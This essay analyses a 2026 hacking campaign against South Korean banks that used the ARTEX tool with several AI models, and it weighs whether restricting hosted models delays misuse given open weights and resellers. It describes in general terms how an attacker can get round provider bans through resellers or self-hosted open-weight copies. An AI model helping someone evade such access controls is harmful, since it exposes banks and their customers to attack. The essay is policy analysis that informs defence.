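The attacker relied mainly on another company's model, although headlines like that one gave Claude a prominent part. His main tool was ARTEX, a security-testing program that needs an AI model to work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that he connected it chiefly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run on other companies' models. In some sessions he ran it on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and on Grok 4.6, from the American company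 xAI. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the model used in the other sessions is unknown. The files therefore don't establish that a Claude model helped with the break-ins.

If Anthropic had banned him on the first day, he would still have had DeepSeek's model, which did most of the work. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that he likely reached it through a reseller. If so, someone else was hosting the model and could have cut him off. But a developer that sells through a reseller may see only the reseller's account, not the customer using it. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so a banned user can look for another host or rent computers and run a copy himself.

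Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that the attacker had fairly limited skills and probably couldn't have carried out the campaign without AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*. This is one expert's judgement about a man nobody has firmly identified, and the files don't show how much of the work the AI did on its own. If Meyers is right, restricting AI could have prevented this harm, but only if the restriction had covered every model good enough for the job.

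After CrowdStrike published its report on 7 October, ARTEX's developer stopped distributing and maintaining the program, and it disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Copies already downloaded still circulate, according to Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques*. Criminals who saved a copy can therefore keep using it, while honest testers have lost a maintained program from a reputable source.

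### Will only outlaws have AI?

Opponents of gun control often say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The ARTEX withdrawal seems to support this argument, which also applies to powerful AI models. Criminals will use stolen accounts or open-weight copies, while hospitals and freelance testers will obey the rules and lose access.

The slogan is overstated even for guns. Later arrest records of people whom California refused handguns suggest that some outlaws did go without. The provider of a hosted model can keep many more outlaws from the newest capability, because thieves have no copy to resell. This protection weakens once an open-weight model can do the same things, and it can't then be restored, because a copied model, unlike a stolen gun, costs almost nothing to copy again.

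Restricting a hosted model therefore delays misuse until a good enough open-weight model appears. The length of the delay depends on the task. A model that trails the best by a year in general ability may already be good enough for a simple break-in. For attacks like those on the South Korean banks, the delay had ended by September 2026. This case doesn't show how long a restriction would delay attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

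Delaying someone's access to a model prevents some harm permanently, even if nobody uses the delay to strengthen defenses. If a fraudster would steal $10,000 a month with the model, keeping him from it for six months saves his victims $60,000. But an attacker who wants to cause one blackout can cause it six months later, unless someone has repaired the power company's systems by then.

An overinclusive restriction on a model can delay defenders for most of the time that it delays attackers. Suppose a new hosted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model will be able to find the same ones 180 days later. If defenders get the hosted model at once and repair five flaws a day, they will have fixed 900 before attackers can use the open-weight model to look for them. If defenders have to wait 120 days for approval, they will have fixed only 300, leaving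 700 for attackers to find.

OpenAI uses a version of this argument to justify giving defenders early access. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company warned that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". It is also offering them $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. OpenAI has a commercial interest in defenders using its models, but the argument doesn't depend on whose models they use.

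Access to AI models may not be enough if other rules make the models hard to use. South Korean banks must keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which makes it harder to use AI models that run on someone else's computers. The authorities began to consider easing these network separation rules after cyberattacks on banks, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). By then, Shinhan Bank alone had reported that the attacks affected about 25,000 of its customers.
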